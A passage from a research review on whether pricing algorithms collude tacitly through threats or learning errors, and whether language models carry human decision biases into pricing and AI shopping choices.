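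Other research shows that the newer methods can reach high prices too. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) finds that both DQN and PPO can learn to charge supra-competitive prices. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes work by Hettich in which a program using a deep network reached collusive prices faster than one using a table, and work by Frick in which another modern method needed far less training than Q-learning. Grondin and colleagues likewise found faster convergence to high prices with a network that remembered ten rounds. They then built a more flexible program that quickly restored high prices against a fixed rival, but they had written the rival's success into the goal of the collusive version. That program shows that a designer can produce collusion on purpose, but not that a program can discover it while pursuing only its own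 profit.

### What a decisive test would look like

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) follows earlier work in calling collusion genuine if reward and punishment sustain the high prices, and spurious if the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut. To tell the two apart, researchers should switch off learning and calculate the best plan against each program's learned responses. With 15 prices, there are too many possible pairs of strategies to check (the number has 530 digits), but finding the best plan against one known strategy is a routine calculation over 225 situations. If no plan earns more than keeping the high price, and high prices disappear in otherwise identical programs that cannot retaliate, the case for genuine collusion is strong.

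Researchers can also test whether a program keeps its strategy when it faces a new opponent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched their programs with an opponent that keeps its price high until the other seller cuts, then charges the competitive price permanently. A competent strategist would avoid undercutting this opponent, but 77 percent of the programs did so within four rounds. When the researchers paired programs from different training sessions, the average price fell from 67 percent to 13 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices. Differences in the prices the programs had learned to charge can't explain this, because programs that had settled on the same price with their old partners did just as badly.

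These tests are demanding, since even a skilled human manager might need time to understand a new competitor. A fair version would also let the programs resume learning and measure how long they take to coordinate and what that costs them. It would include unequal programs and count profits from the first day of use. Q-learning does poorly on that last measure. Den Boer and colleagues found that the first alternative pricing rule they tried earned more. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso designed most of their tests to also work on neural networks, but leave open whether deep learners would pass them.

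## Whether the learning rule itself pushes prices up

Learning programs could also set high prices because the way they learn makes each of them underestimate what a price cut would earn. Economists have found several ways this can happen, some of them in markets where no program remembers past prices.

### Where inductive bias comes in

An update rule contains inductive bias. A basic Q-learning program revises only its estimate for the price it has just charged, so it does not use sales at $9 as evidence about $8.90. Fitting a straight line instead assumes that sales at some prices are informative about sales at every other price.

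Exploration fits the definition of inductive bias less well because it determines which prices a program tries, but not what estimates the update rule produces from a given set of records. Its long-run effect is similar, though, because a program that stops trying a price keeps whatever estimate it has for that price.

Unlike Mitchell's learner, whose examples don't depend on its conclusions, a pricing program influences the data it learns from. Its estimates determine its next price, which affects both the data it collects and the data its rivals collect. An error in those estimates can therefore produce evidence that seems to confirm it.

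A learning error is a systematic mistake in a program's estimates of what its prices are worth. An unsuitable inductive bias can cause one, but so can too little exploration or bad luck.

### A demand model that leaves out the rival

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each of them sells

$$q = 10 - 2p + r$$

where $p$ is its own price and $r$ the rival's. The competitive price is 3.33, at which each seller earns 22.2 a round. The monopoly price is 5, at which each earns 25. If both charge 5, either of them could earn 28.1 by cutting its price to 3.75 while the other stays put.

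Now suppose each seller's program records only the seller's own prices and sales, and the two prices have always moved together. Then $r = p$ in every round, and the records follow the line

$$q = 10 - 2p + p = 10 - p$$

The program fits this line, predicts a profit of $p(10-p)$, and charges 5. Both sellers end up at the monopoly price without any threat. The line predicts that a cut to 3.75 would raise sales from 5 to 6.25, but they would rise to 7.5. A seller can't detect this mistake from its own records because the line fits every past sale exactly.

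Leaving out the rival is not enough to raise prices. If the two prices vary independently, the program mistakes the rival's average effect for part of general demand. It fits $q = (10 + \bar{r}) - 2p$, where $\bar{r}$ is the rival's average price. The slope is now correct, and both sellers settle at 3.33. There are cases in between, too. If a rival's price tends to be higher by $\rho$ whenever a seller's own price is higher by 1, both programs settle at

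$$p = \frac{10}{3 - \rho}$$

which gives 3.33 when $\rho$ is 0, 4 when it is 0.5, and 5 when it is 1.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, derive the two extreme cases for any straight-line demand. They also summarise a 2015 result by Cooper and colleagues on programs that ignore the rival, which shows how much depends on a program's other assumptions. A program that already has the correct slope and estimates only the intercept ends up at the competitive price, while one that has the correct intercept and estimates only the slope ends up at the monopoly price.

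The harder question is why prices would move together when each program chooses its own. Hansen and colleagues study programs that keep an average profit for each price and add a bonus to it, which is larger for prices they have tried less often. The program then charges the price with the highest total. In the example market, suppose only prices of 4 and 5 are available. A seller's profits are:

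| Seller's own price | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 28 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 |

A price of 4 earns more whichever price the rival chooses. Each program first tries both prices once. If one starts with 5 and the other with 4, they earn 20 and 28, and in the second round they swap. Both now have the same record, 28 for the price of 4 and 20 for the price of 5. Because they also follow the same rule, they choose the same price in every later round. Neither earns the 28 from undercutting again. A price of 5 now always earns 25 and a price of 4 always earns 24, so both programs come to favour 5. Hansen and colleagues prove that this happens in every market of this kind if demand has no random variation.

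They also simulated a market with 91 possible prices, a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. After two million rounds, the median price was 0.47 when demand was very noisy and 0.75 when it had almost no noise. Noise gives the two programs different records, so they stop trying the same prices at the same time. In the noisiest market, only 3 percent of runs ended with the two prices within a cent of each other, compared with 69 percent in the least noisy one. When the researchers replaced the bonus with a rule that picks a random price 1 percent of the time, prices ended near the competitive price at every noise level.

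Data from Amazon loosely fit this explanation. Among 830 popular products, Hansen and colleagues found that the prices of the top two sellers tended to be either almost unrelated or almost perfectly correlated. When demand was steadier, judged by how evenly new reviews arrived, the top two sellers' prices were more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. But sellers' costs may also have moved together. The researchers had no data on costs or on which programs the sellers used, and they don't claim that their mechanism produced the pattern.

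Baek and colleagues find another source of correlation in programs that fit a straight line and leave out rivals' prices. Each program first charges random prices around some average, independently of the others, and then follows its fitted line. Suppose both sellers in the example begin around 2.50. Their prices are uncorrelated at first, so each program responds correctly to its rival's average price and charges about 3.13. But because both have now raised their prices, each seller's own higher price coincides with its rival's in its records. The fitted line becomes less steep, so the program raises its price again and the correlation grows.

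Baek and colleagues prove that if the initial prices vary very little and the programs run long enough, sellers that start below the competitive price end up at the monopoly price, and sellers that start between the two prices stay where they started. If they start at 4, for instance, the correlation builds up until 4 is the best price according to the fitted line. Prices then stop changing and the programs receive no new information. More variation in the initial prices brings the outcome closer to the competitive price, because it gives each program more evidence that is unrelated to its rival's price.

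These programs are much faster than Q-learning, so the objection that collusion by Q-learning takes years doesn't apply to them. Baek and colleagues simulated the rental market of central Boston with 801 representative flats, each priced by its own program. They set the flats' costs so that the rents in the data were the competitive ones, which means the simulation can't show whether actual rents are too high. Under most starting conditions, simulated rents rose above the competitive level. They were already above it after five rounds of following the fitted model, and most of the increase came within 50 rounds.

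### Learning only from the price charged

A program can also reach high prices without fitting any model of demand. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, study two sellers of an identical product that costs 2 to make. Buyers choose the cheaper seller, split evenly if prices are equal, and pay at most 10. With 100 possible prices, the competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13, and the monopoly price is 10. The programs that set the sellers' prices have no memory of past prices and give no weight to future profit, so they can't keep prices high by threatening to punish price cuts.

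The researchers compared three ways of learning, with 100 runs of each:

| What the program updates after each round | Lowest price | Median price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the estimate for the price it charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| All estimates, using what each price would have earned | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Some other estimates too, using only the rule that a higher price never sells more | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

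Since the market was the same in all three cases, the learning rule must explain the difference. The programs in the first row start with estimates between 10 and 20, higher than any possible profit, so at first they keep trying other prices. Their learning rate is 0.1.

Suppose, with rounded prices, that a program's estimate for 8.90 starts at 15. Each time it charges 8.90 and the rival charges less, it sells nothing and the estimate falls by a tenth. After 14 such rounds the estimate is about 3.4. Later both programs happen to charge 9, and each earns 3.5. If no other estimate is higher, both stay at 9 permanently. Charging 8.90 would now win the whole market and earn 6.9, but the estimate is still 3.4 because it comes from rounds in which the rival charged less. The program always charges the price with the highest estimate, so it never tries 8.90 again and the estimate is never corrected.

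Low prices are less likely to last in this way. If both programs charge 3, each earns 0.5, and some other price probably still has a higher estimate. The programs then keep trying other prices until both charge one that earns more than their estimates for the rest.

The third learning rule in the table needs very little extra information. If a program sells nothing at 5, it can infer that it would have sold nothing at 6, and lower its estimates for all higher prices. This removes most of the overpricing. In a longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), Asker and colleagues point out that even a simple shopkeeper reasons like this, and they expect a sophisticated pricing program to as well. Much research on pricing programs assumes that a program learns only from the price it charged, but they regard this as one extreme of a range.

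*Learning to Charge More* summarizes Abada and Lambin (2023) as attributing seemingly collusive prices among Q-learning programs to imperfect exploration rather than to sophistication. But when Asker and colleagues added random exploration for twice as long as their original programs took to settle, prices fell only a little. Prices fell more when they added competitors, and ended close to the competitive level with five sellers that gave no weight to future profit.

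In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman prove that Q-learning programs can get stuck at a high price even if they remember the previous round's prices. Their programs start with an estimate of zero for every price, explore for a limited time, and then always charge the price with the highest estimate. They can get stuck if they all happen to charge the same high price throughout exploration, because that price then has a positive estimate while the estimate for undercutting is still zero.

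This sequence is improbable. With two sellers and 15 prices, the probability that both choose a particular price in the first round is only 1 in 225, though it grows as their estimates for that price rise. The proof shows that programs can get stuck at a high price without punishing anyone, not that they usually do. The proof also applies equally to the competitive price. Under other conditions, the same kind of program can learn to punish price cuts, so Q-learning can produce strategies as well as errors.

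### Estimates that move together

Random exploration doesn't always keep programs from making the same error. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Banchio and Mantegazza describe a market with two sellers, no costs and two possible prices, 0.50 and 2. Each seller earns 1 if both charge 2, and about 0.63 if both charge 0.50. If only one charges 0.50, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing.

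Suppose both programs usually charge 2 and occasionally try a random price. Trying 0.50 mostly earns 1.25, so the estimate of what 0.50 earns slowly rises until one program switches to it. The other program now earns nothing at 2 and soon switches too. With both at 0.50, each earns only 0.63, and the estimate for 0.50 falls quickly because the programs charge that price in almost every round. They rarely try 2, so its estimate changes slowly and still mostly reflects rounds in which both charged 2. The estimate for 0.50 soon falls below the estimate for 2, and both programs go back to 2.

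The programs have no memory of past prices, and neither responds directly to the other's price, although from outside this looks like a price war followed by a truce. Banchio and Mantegazza call the link between the two sets of estimates "spontaneous coupling".

They calculate how much exploration would prevent it in a related game. Two players each decide whether to put 2 dollars into a shared pool, which grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 before they split it equally. Each player does better by keeping the money, but both do better if both contribute. Programs can keep contributing most of the time if the share of rounds in which they explore is below

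$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

When $g$ is 1.8, this is 67 percent. Researchers typically use 10 percent or less, and a shop could hardly set two-thirds of its prices at random. The proof assumes that both programs start with identical estimates. In simulations without that assumption, the programs behaved more erratically but still contributed about as often.

The problem disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for instance by calculating after each round what every price would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such programs learn to choose the action that is best whatever others do, if there is one. Their results also explain why programs that updated all their estimates reached the competitive price in the study by Asker and colleagues.

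Random exploration removed high prices in the simulations of Hansen and colleagues but not in those of Banchio and Mantegazza. One difference is that Hansen and colleagues' programs average over all past rounds, while Banchio and Mantegazza's give more weight to recent ones, which lets their estimates swing up and down together. Baek and colleagues cite a proof by Bichler and others that one family of trial-and-error methods always ends up at the competitive outcome in repeated price competition.

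### Bad luck that is never corrected

The next mechanism can work without a rival. Suppose an action earns 10 on average, but each attempt earns either 4 or 16. An alternative always earns 8. If a program earns 16 on its first attempt, it tries the action again, and its estimate can fall towards 10. If it earns 4, it switches to the alternative, and its estimate stays at 4 because it makes no more attempts. Even if every program that first earned 16 reached the correct estimate of 10, the average estimate across all programs would be 7.

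*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) finds this error among Q-learning programs that trade a financial asset. Each program is given the asset's true value. Large trades based on that information move the market price and reduce the profit of all the programs. They earn more together if they all trade cautiously, much as sellers do when they all keep prices high.

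Other investors trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and the programs can't predict these trades. A program that buys heavily just as these investors do pays too much and loses money. It then avoids buying heavily, even if doing so is profitable on average. When the unpredictable trades go the other way, the program makes a large gain, buys heavily again and gets a more accurate estimate of how profitable that is. Programs therefore learn to trade too cautiously, which raises their joint profit.

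Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and contrast it with "artificial intelligence", in which programs learn a threat. The programs trade cautiously until the price moves further than it should, and then trade aggressively for a time. The researchers first worked out that fully rational traders can sustain such a threat only if two conditions hold. There must be little unpredictable trading, so that traders can tell from the price whether someone has stopped trading cautiously, and the price must not already reflect the asset's value closely, so that there is still profit to protect.

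In the simulations, programs learned the threat only when both conditions held. In other markets, learning errors still raised their profits above the competitive level, provided they all used equally simple algorithms.

The same error could lower prices in a shop. It works against whichever action has the most variable results, and in some markets that is charging a high price, which may bring in either a few very profitable sales or none. Most examples so far support Ezrachi and Stucke's unstated premise that programs' failings lower prices less often than human failings do. But researchers were looking for high prices, and *Learning to Charge More* proves that a program can also get stuck at a low price.

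A program may not need a complicated learning method to push prices up. In *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues study a market with one trader who quotes prices and one who accepts or declines them. Both use simple rules such as gradient ascent, which adjusts an action step by step in the direction that increases profit. They still end up with strategies that raise prices above the competitive level.

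### Telling an error from a strategy

The clearest evidence for learning error comes from markets where programs can't punish rivals, such as the first market Asker and colleagues studied. But learning error may not explain every high price, since Calvano and colleagues' programs kept prices high only when they had memory.

Asker and colleagues ran a better test in their longer paper. They gave programs memory, had them weigh future profit, and then changed only what the programs learned from. Programs that could calculate what every price would have earned still charged more than the competitive level, but significantly less than programs that learned only from the price they charged. The researchers found that threats explain some of the remaining gap, but that a significant part of it had nothing to do with punishment, so threats and learning errors can evidently raise prices in the same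 market.

*Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021) replies to an earlier version of Asker and colleagues' work. It argues that their programs get stuck because they explore mechanically, trying a price only while its high starting estimate lasts. It also argues that programs that learn only from the price charged do find genuinely collusive strategies when they explore at random. In later experiments by Asker and colleagues, prices stay high with random exploration, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because a program with memory could keep prices high either by mistake or with a threat. Telling the two apart requires checking directly whether a price cut would be profitable, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did.

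Comparing quiet markets with noisy ones does little to show whether the learning rule or threats between sellers push prices up. Hansen and colleagues' programs charged more when demand was steady because their experiments stayed synchronized. But steady demand also helps sellers that rely on threats, because it causes fewer false alarms. Dou and colleagues' trading market is more informative because theory rules out threats when unpredictable trading is heavy, so profits above the competitive level in those conditions must have another cause.

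*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of a pricing program as a commitment. One seller commits to a no-regret program, which in the long run earns at least about as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. A second seller then chooses its pricing in response to that program. According to Baek and colleagues' summary, prices end up above the competitive level. The first seller's program is reasonable by a common standard and the second seller is close to maximising its profit, so neither "threat" nor "mistake" describes the result well.

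### Whether a firm would fix the error

Calvano and colleagues doubted that firms would keep using software that failed badly. Their doubt is reasonable for errors that lose money, but the errors described here raise profits as long as rivals make them too. In the example with two sellers, each program predicts a profit of 25 at a price of 5, and each seller earns exactly that, compared with 22.2 under full competition. A manager who compares profits with last year's or with the program's forecast has no reason to complain.

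A manager would have to test a different price to discover the error. If one seller charged 4.50 for a round while its rival stayed at 5, its program would predict 5.5 sales, but it would sell 6 and earn a profit of 27 instead of 25. In a real shop, random variation could hide a difference of that size, so the test would need many rounds. In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild showed that a seller that doesn't know its demand may settle on the wrong price even if it experiments as much as is worthwhile.

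The rule that raising a price never increases sales takes very little work to program, and it removed most of the overpricing in Asker and colleagues' market. A competent software company seems unlikely to leave it out. It is more plausible that a company would leave out rivals' prices, because they may be expensive or impossible to collect.

In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) analyse whether a seller gains by taking its rivals into account. In their model, sellers estimate straight-line demand from noisy sales and keep adding small random changes to their prices. If every seller ignores its rivals and the random changes fade, luck determines where prices end up. With the usual amount of random variation, one simulated pair of sellers finished near the competitive price, another near the collusive price and a third in between.

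Wu and Zeevi argue that this situation won't last. A seller that varies its price more than its rivals learns more about its own demand and earns more, so each seller has a reason to explore more than the others. Once all of them explore heavily and permanently, prices converge to the competitive level, but the constant experiments cost every seller some revenue. A seller that includes rivals' prices in its demand model avoids that cost. In the long run, each seller does better by including them whatever the others do, and if all sellers do so, prices are competitive.

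This conclusion depends on sellers increasing their exploration. Suppose two sellers have drifted to a price of 5 and stopped experimenting, and each earns 25 a round. If one switches to the correct model and charges 3.75, it earns 28.1 and its rival's profit falls to 18.8. The rival's program eventually adapts, both prices fall to 3.33, and each seller earns 22.2. Compared with leaving its software alone, the seller that switched gains about 3 a round at first and loses about 3 a round later.

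This is much like the temptation to cut prices, except that the gain may last longer. A program that averages over years of sales data adapts slowly, so the better-informed seller could profit for a long time before prices fall. An impatient firm would therefore fix the error, but a patient one that understood the situation might not. Hansen and colleagues suggest that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified".

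*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) examines this choice as a game between the people who design the programs. It concludes that algorithms can collude only if their designers coordinate the programs' settings, and that such coordination amounts to explicit collusion. The argument fits Q-learning, where programs that explore at different speeds have trouble keeping profits high. It is less convincing for the programs of Baek and colleagues, which choose their initial prices independently and need only share a simple and common way of estimating demand. Firms could all use that method because it is cheap, without coordinating.

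## Whether language models carry human biases into economic choices

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of mostly human writing, then adjust it towards the answers that human raters prefer. Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2023) worry in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* that both the writing and the ratings may be highly biased.

Human habits of judgment can enter a language model through its training data, since people write about their own biased choices. These habits can also act as inductive bias. For example, if a shop gives a model only one week of sales and asks for a price, what the model learned from human writing affects its answer.

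But human writing also includes textbooks that explain these biases and how to avoid them. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites one group that found that biases in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another that found that training models to follow instructions can introduce new biases.

### One gamble in two descriptions

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses a question that Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky asked people in 1979. In one version, you have received $1,000 and choose between a 50 percent chance of winning another $1,000 and a certain gain of $500. In the other, you have received $2,000 and choose between a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500.

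| Version | If you gamble, you end up with | If you play safe, you end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1,000 or 2,000, equally likely | 1,500 |
| Loss | 1,000 or 2,000, equally likely | 1,500 |

Most people show a framing effect by choosing the safe option in the gain version and gambling in the loss version, although the final amounts are identical.

Bini and colleagues put both versions in a single request and repeat it 100 times, because a model's answers vary. They count choosing the safe option both times as rational, and switching the way most people do as human-like. They put all other answers in a third category, including gambling both times, although that is as consistent as choosing the safe option both times.

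### Famous questions in the training data

A model's training data probably includes many accounts of this experiment and its usual result, so the model may give the human answer by reproducing what subjects in such studies do. Bose (2026) tests this in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* by varying whether the prompt names the experiment or presents it as a routine task, and whether the content is familiar or invented, such as a logistics failure in place of the textbook disease outbreak.

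These are the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI:

| Bias | People | Familiar, unnamed | Familiar, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The framing figure is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording. The model showed the effect only when the prompt named the experiment. Recall of the textbook percentages can't explain this, because the effect was larger for the invented scenario. The model may have learned how subjects in a framing experiment are supposed to behave. A shop's pricing prompt wouldn't name the experiment, so the results from prompts that didn't name it are more relevant to business.

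Anchoring is the influence of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. A score of 0 means the number had no influence, and 1 means the estimate followed it completely. People score in between. The anchor had no effect when the model could answer correctly without it, but the model more or less repeated the anchor when the quantity was invented. Bose points out that repeating it may be sensible, since the anchor was then the only information available. A new product without a sales history resembles an invented quantity, so a supplier's suggested price could strongly influence a model.

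GPT-4 may have seen the classic questions in training, so Chen and colleagues also rewrote them as business problems. In one classic question, people forced to play Russian roulette can pay to have a bullet removed from the revolver. Going from four bullets to three reduces the risk of death by one chance in six, as does going from one to none, but people would pay more to remove the last bullet. GPT-4 showed the same preference. In the business versions, it preferred to reduce the larger risk.

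Rewriting a problem can change the right answer, however. In one version, a factory needs parts from two suppliers, who deliver late with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/6. The factory can reduce the first probability to 1/2 or the second to zero. If delays are independent, the chance that both suppliers deliver on time is 28 percent without help, 42 percent if the factory helps the worse supplier, and 33 percent if it helps the better one. GPT-4 was therefore correct to prefer helping the worse supplier. In another version, about training technicians, both options improve the outcome equally, so the same preference is a bias, in the opposite direction from people's.

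### Where models resemble people

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases. According to the published version of their study, *A Manager and an AI Walk Into a Bar*, the models behaved like people in almost half of the experiments.

They did well on problems with a calculable answer. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test finds every case but also gives a false positive for 5 percent of healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is

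$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.02$$

GPT-4 answered this question correctly every time. When researchers asked 60 people at Harvard Medical School in the 1970s, only 11 answered correctly, and nearly half said 95 percent.

The models were worse at producing random sequences. People who invent a series of coin tosses switch between heads and tails too often, and both models did the same. In a pricing version, they had to decide at random whether a product would be on sale on each of 50 days. The correlation between one day and the next was −0.39 for GPT-4 and −0.14 for GPT-3.5, while a random sequence would give about zero. After a sale day, GPT-4's chance of another sale was therefore roughly 30 percent instead of 50, a pattern that customers or rivals could exploit.

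Bini and colleagues gave 16 questions to 12 models from about 2023 and 2024, drawn from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, and six were about preferences, such as choosing between gambles. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions but mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions. Within families, larger and newer models were more rational about beliefs and more human-like in their preferences. For example, Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one preference question, and the newer Claude 3 Opus to four.

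They suspect that training on human ratings partly causes the preferences, and that more data and computing power improve the beliefs. Neither study tests this explanation, though Chen and colleagues found a similar split between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Where models are more consistent than people

Economists can also test whether choices are consistent with each other without deciding which choice is right. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which a model divides 100 points between two accounts over 25 rounds. The exchange rate between points and money changes from round to round, and in the risk version, the account that pays out is chosen at random.

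Suppose a point is worth $2 in account A and $1 in account B, and the model puts 20 of its 100 points in A and 80 in B, for $40 in A and $80 in B. In another round the rates are reversed, and it puts 80 points in A and 20 in B, for $80 in A and $40 in B. In each round, it could have reached the outcome it chose in the other round with 80 points and had 20 left over. No stable preference for more money can explain both choices. The usual consistency index is 1 for choices without such contradictions and would be 0.80 for this pair.

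*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had an average consistency score above 0.997 in a 2023 study by Yiting Chen and others, across choices about risk, time, sharing and food. Human subjects in comparable experiments scored lower. But a high score doesn't require good judgment, since a model that always split its points equally, whatever the exchange rates, would score a perfect 1. The same source cites a finding that consistency drops substantially when the prompt gives the model a role such as "economist". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of this kind depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

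Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the options consistently and almost never preferred an investment with both a lower return and a higher risk. All were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so a firm that switches to another developer's model may unintentionally change its attitude to risk.

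The strength of these preferences was less stable. How strongly a model favoured an option could change when that option moved to another place in the list or when a third, clearly worse option was added. These changes affected the final choice only when two options were nearly equal in value. Competing prices are often nearly equal, so this could matter in a shop.

### Errors in the opposite direction

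Kraishan tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, from four developers on 30 management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and one designed to trigger a bias. The score is the shift in the model's answer between the two versions, as a share of the answer scale. A positive score means the answer shifted in the direction typical of people.

Only anchoring had a clearly positive average, at 0.16. Framing averaged −0.34, so the wording pushed the models in the opposite direction from people. Loss aversion averaged −0.59, but the margin of error just includes zero because results varied widely across the five scenarios. Kraishan suggests that a model trained to give "rational" answers may choose the option with the highest average payoff, which looks like reversed loss aversion in this test.

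Ezrachi and Stucke claim that algorithms can avoid loss aversion, the sunk cost fallacy and framing effects. For language models, the evidence for this is strongest on sunk costs. Bose found no effect under any condition, INFORMS's *AI Thinks Like Us* lists the sunk cost fallacy among the biases ChatGPT did not share, and Kraishan's models were slightly biased against sticking with a failing course of action, a related habit. The evidence on loss aversion is suggestive. The claim fails for many models on framing, although some of them err in a direction that human biases would not predict.

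### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which resembles Kahneman's deliberate System 2. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between gambles. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, behaved much like an agent that always picks the higher average payoff. Correlations with this agent were 0.86 to 1 for the leading reasoning models, below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people.

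The wording and order of the options had little effect on reasoning models. Conversational models were more sensitive to framing than people were, and their answers did not closely match people's. The highest correlation between any leading model's answers and the human answers was 0.42. Ge and colleagues compared related open models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning probably explains the difference between reasoning and conversational models. They used only three basic pairs of gambles, chosen to resemble the classic pairs in which people depart from the highest average payoff.

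Kraishan found no such benefit. Reasoning models were slightly more biased than non-reasoning ones, by 0.03 on the same scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias either, but the models did not reason for long. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, whatever limit Kraishan set.

The two studies may differ because of their tasks. Ge and colleagues' gambles have payoffs that a model can average, while a management scenario often leaves nothing to calculate. Pricing involves both kinds of task. A model can compute the profit from last week's sales, but it has to guess how a rival will respond to a price cut.

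Extra information can reduce framing effects in models that answer without reasoning. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, offered six models a safe and a risky response to an outbreak, a threatened reserve fund, a storm or a wildfire. The models chose the safe response 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the options were worded as losses than when they were worded as gains. When the models could read four cards with details about the options, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66.

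This doesn't prove that information makes GPT-4.1 less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards counted against the risky option, which gave the model a reason to choose the safe option under either wording. The outbreak scenario also uses the same numbers as a famous question by Tversky and Kahneman, and the researchers could not check whether the models had seen their scenarios in training.

### Whether instructions remove bias

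Bini and colleagues told the models to answer as a rational investor who maximises expected utility, the standard economic model of choice under risk. This raised the share of rational answers by only 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 on questions about beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, cut the share of rational answers on three questions about risk by about 29 points.

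This fits Bose's finding that naming an experiment can bring out the bias. A narrower instruction may work better. Kraishan asked models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, and anchoring fell in all five scenarios. But the average reduction was only 0.015, and with so few scenarios it was not statistically significant.

Further training is more powerful. Buchanan and Foster used it to make an open model's choices closely match a risk attitude they had set in advance. A firm with access to a model's internal settings could therefore choose its risk attitude instead of accepting the one the developer's training produced.

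### Biases of AI shopping assistants

Language models can also act as buyers, and their biases then affect what sellers can charge. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store that displays eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among them.

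All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. The estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the one at the top left 37 percent of the time and the one at the bottom right 4 percent of the time. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference. An update to Gemini moved its preference from the bottom row to the top.

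The models were less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored" and more likely to choose those marked "Overall Pick". When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time. Sellers can exploit these tendencies. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite product descriptions, the products' average market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model.

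Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure this kind of influence in money. They show a model two matched products, add a sales message to one, and raise that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. In 113,472 trials with seven models, they found six messages that each won at least 95 percent of choices at equal prices. The weakest of these offset a price increase of 1.6 percent, and the strongest offset an increase of 21.4 percent.

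Not all of this is bias, since "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" may tell a buyer something about quality. But "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" contains the same information as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", and this change of wording produced one of the largest premiums. A seller can collect such a premium without coordinating with rivals, though much of the advantage would probably disappear if every seller used the same wording.

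Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulates what happens if a platform and its sellers all learn to exploit these biases. The simulated shopping assistant is a formula set to match published measurements, not a working language model. The platform uses Q-learning to decide how to rank and label six products. The sellers use it to decide how much to bid for a good position and how aggressively to word their descriptions.

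Consumer surplus, here the quality of the purchased product minus its price, fell by 37.1 percent when both the platform and the sellers learned, and by 27.0 percent when only the platform learned. It rose by 9.6 percent when only the sellers learned and the platform kept ranking by quality, because better sellers earned more per sale and could invest more in their descriptions. Position bias caused most of the loss, reducing surplus by 29.4 percent even without the other biases.

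Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion", but it is not tacit collusion in the usual economic sense, because prices in the simulation never change. Buyers lose because the assistant picks worse products.

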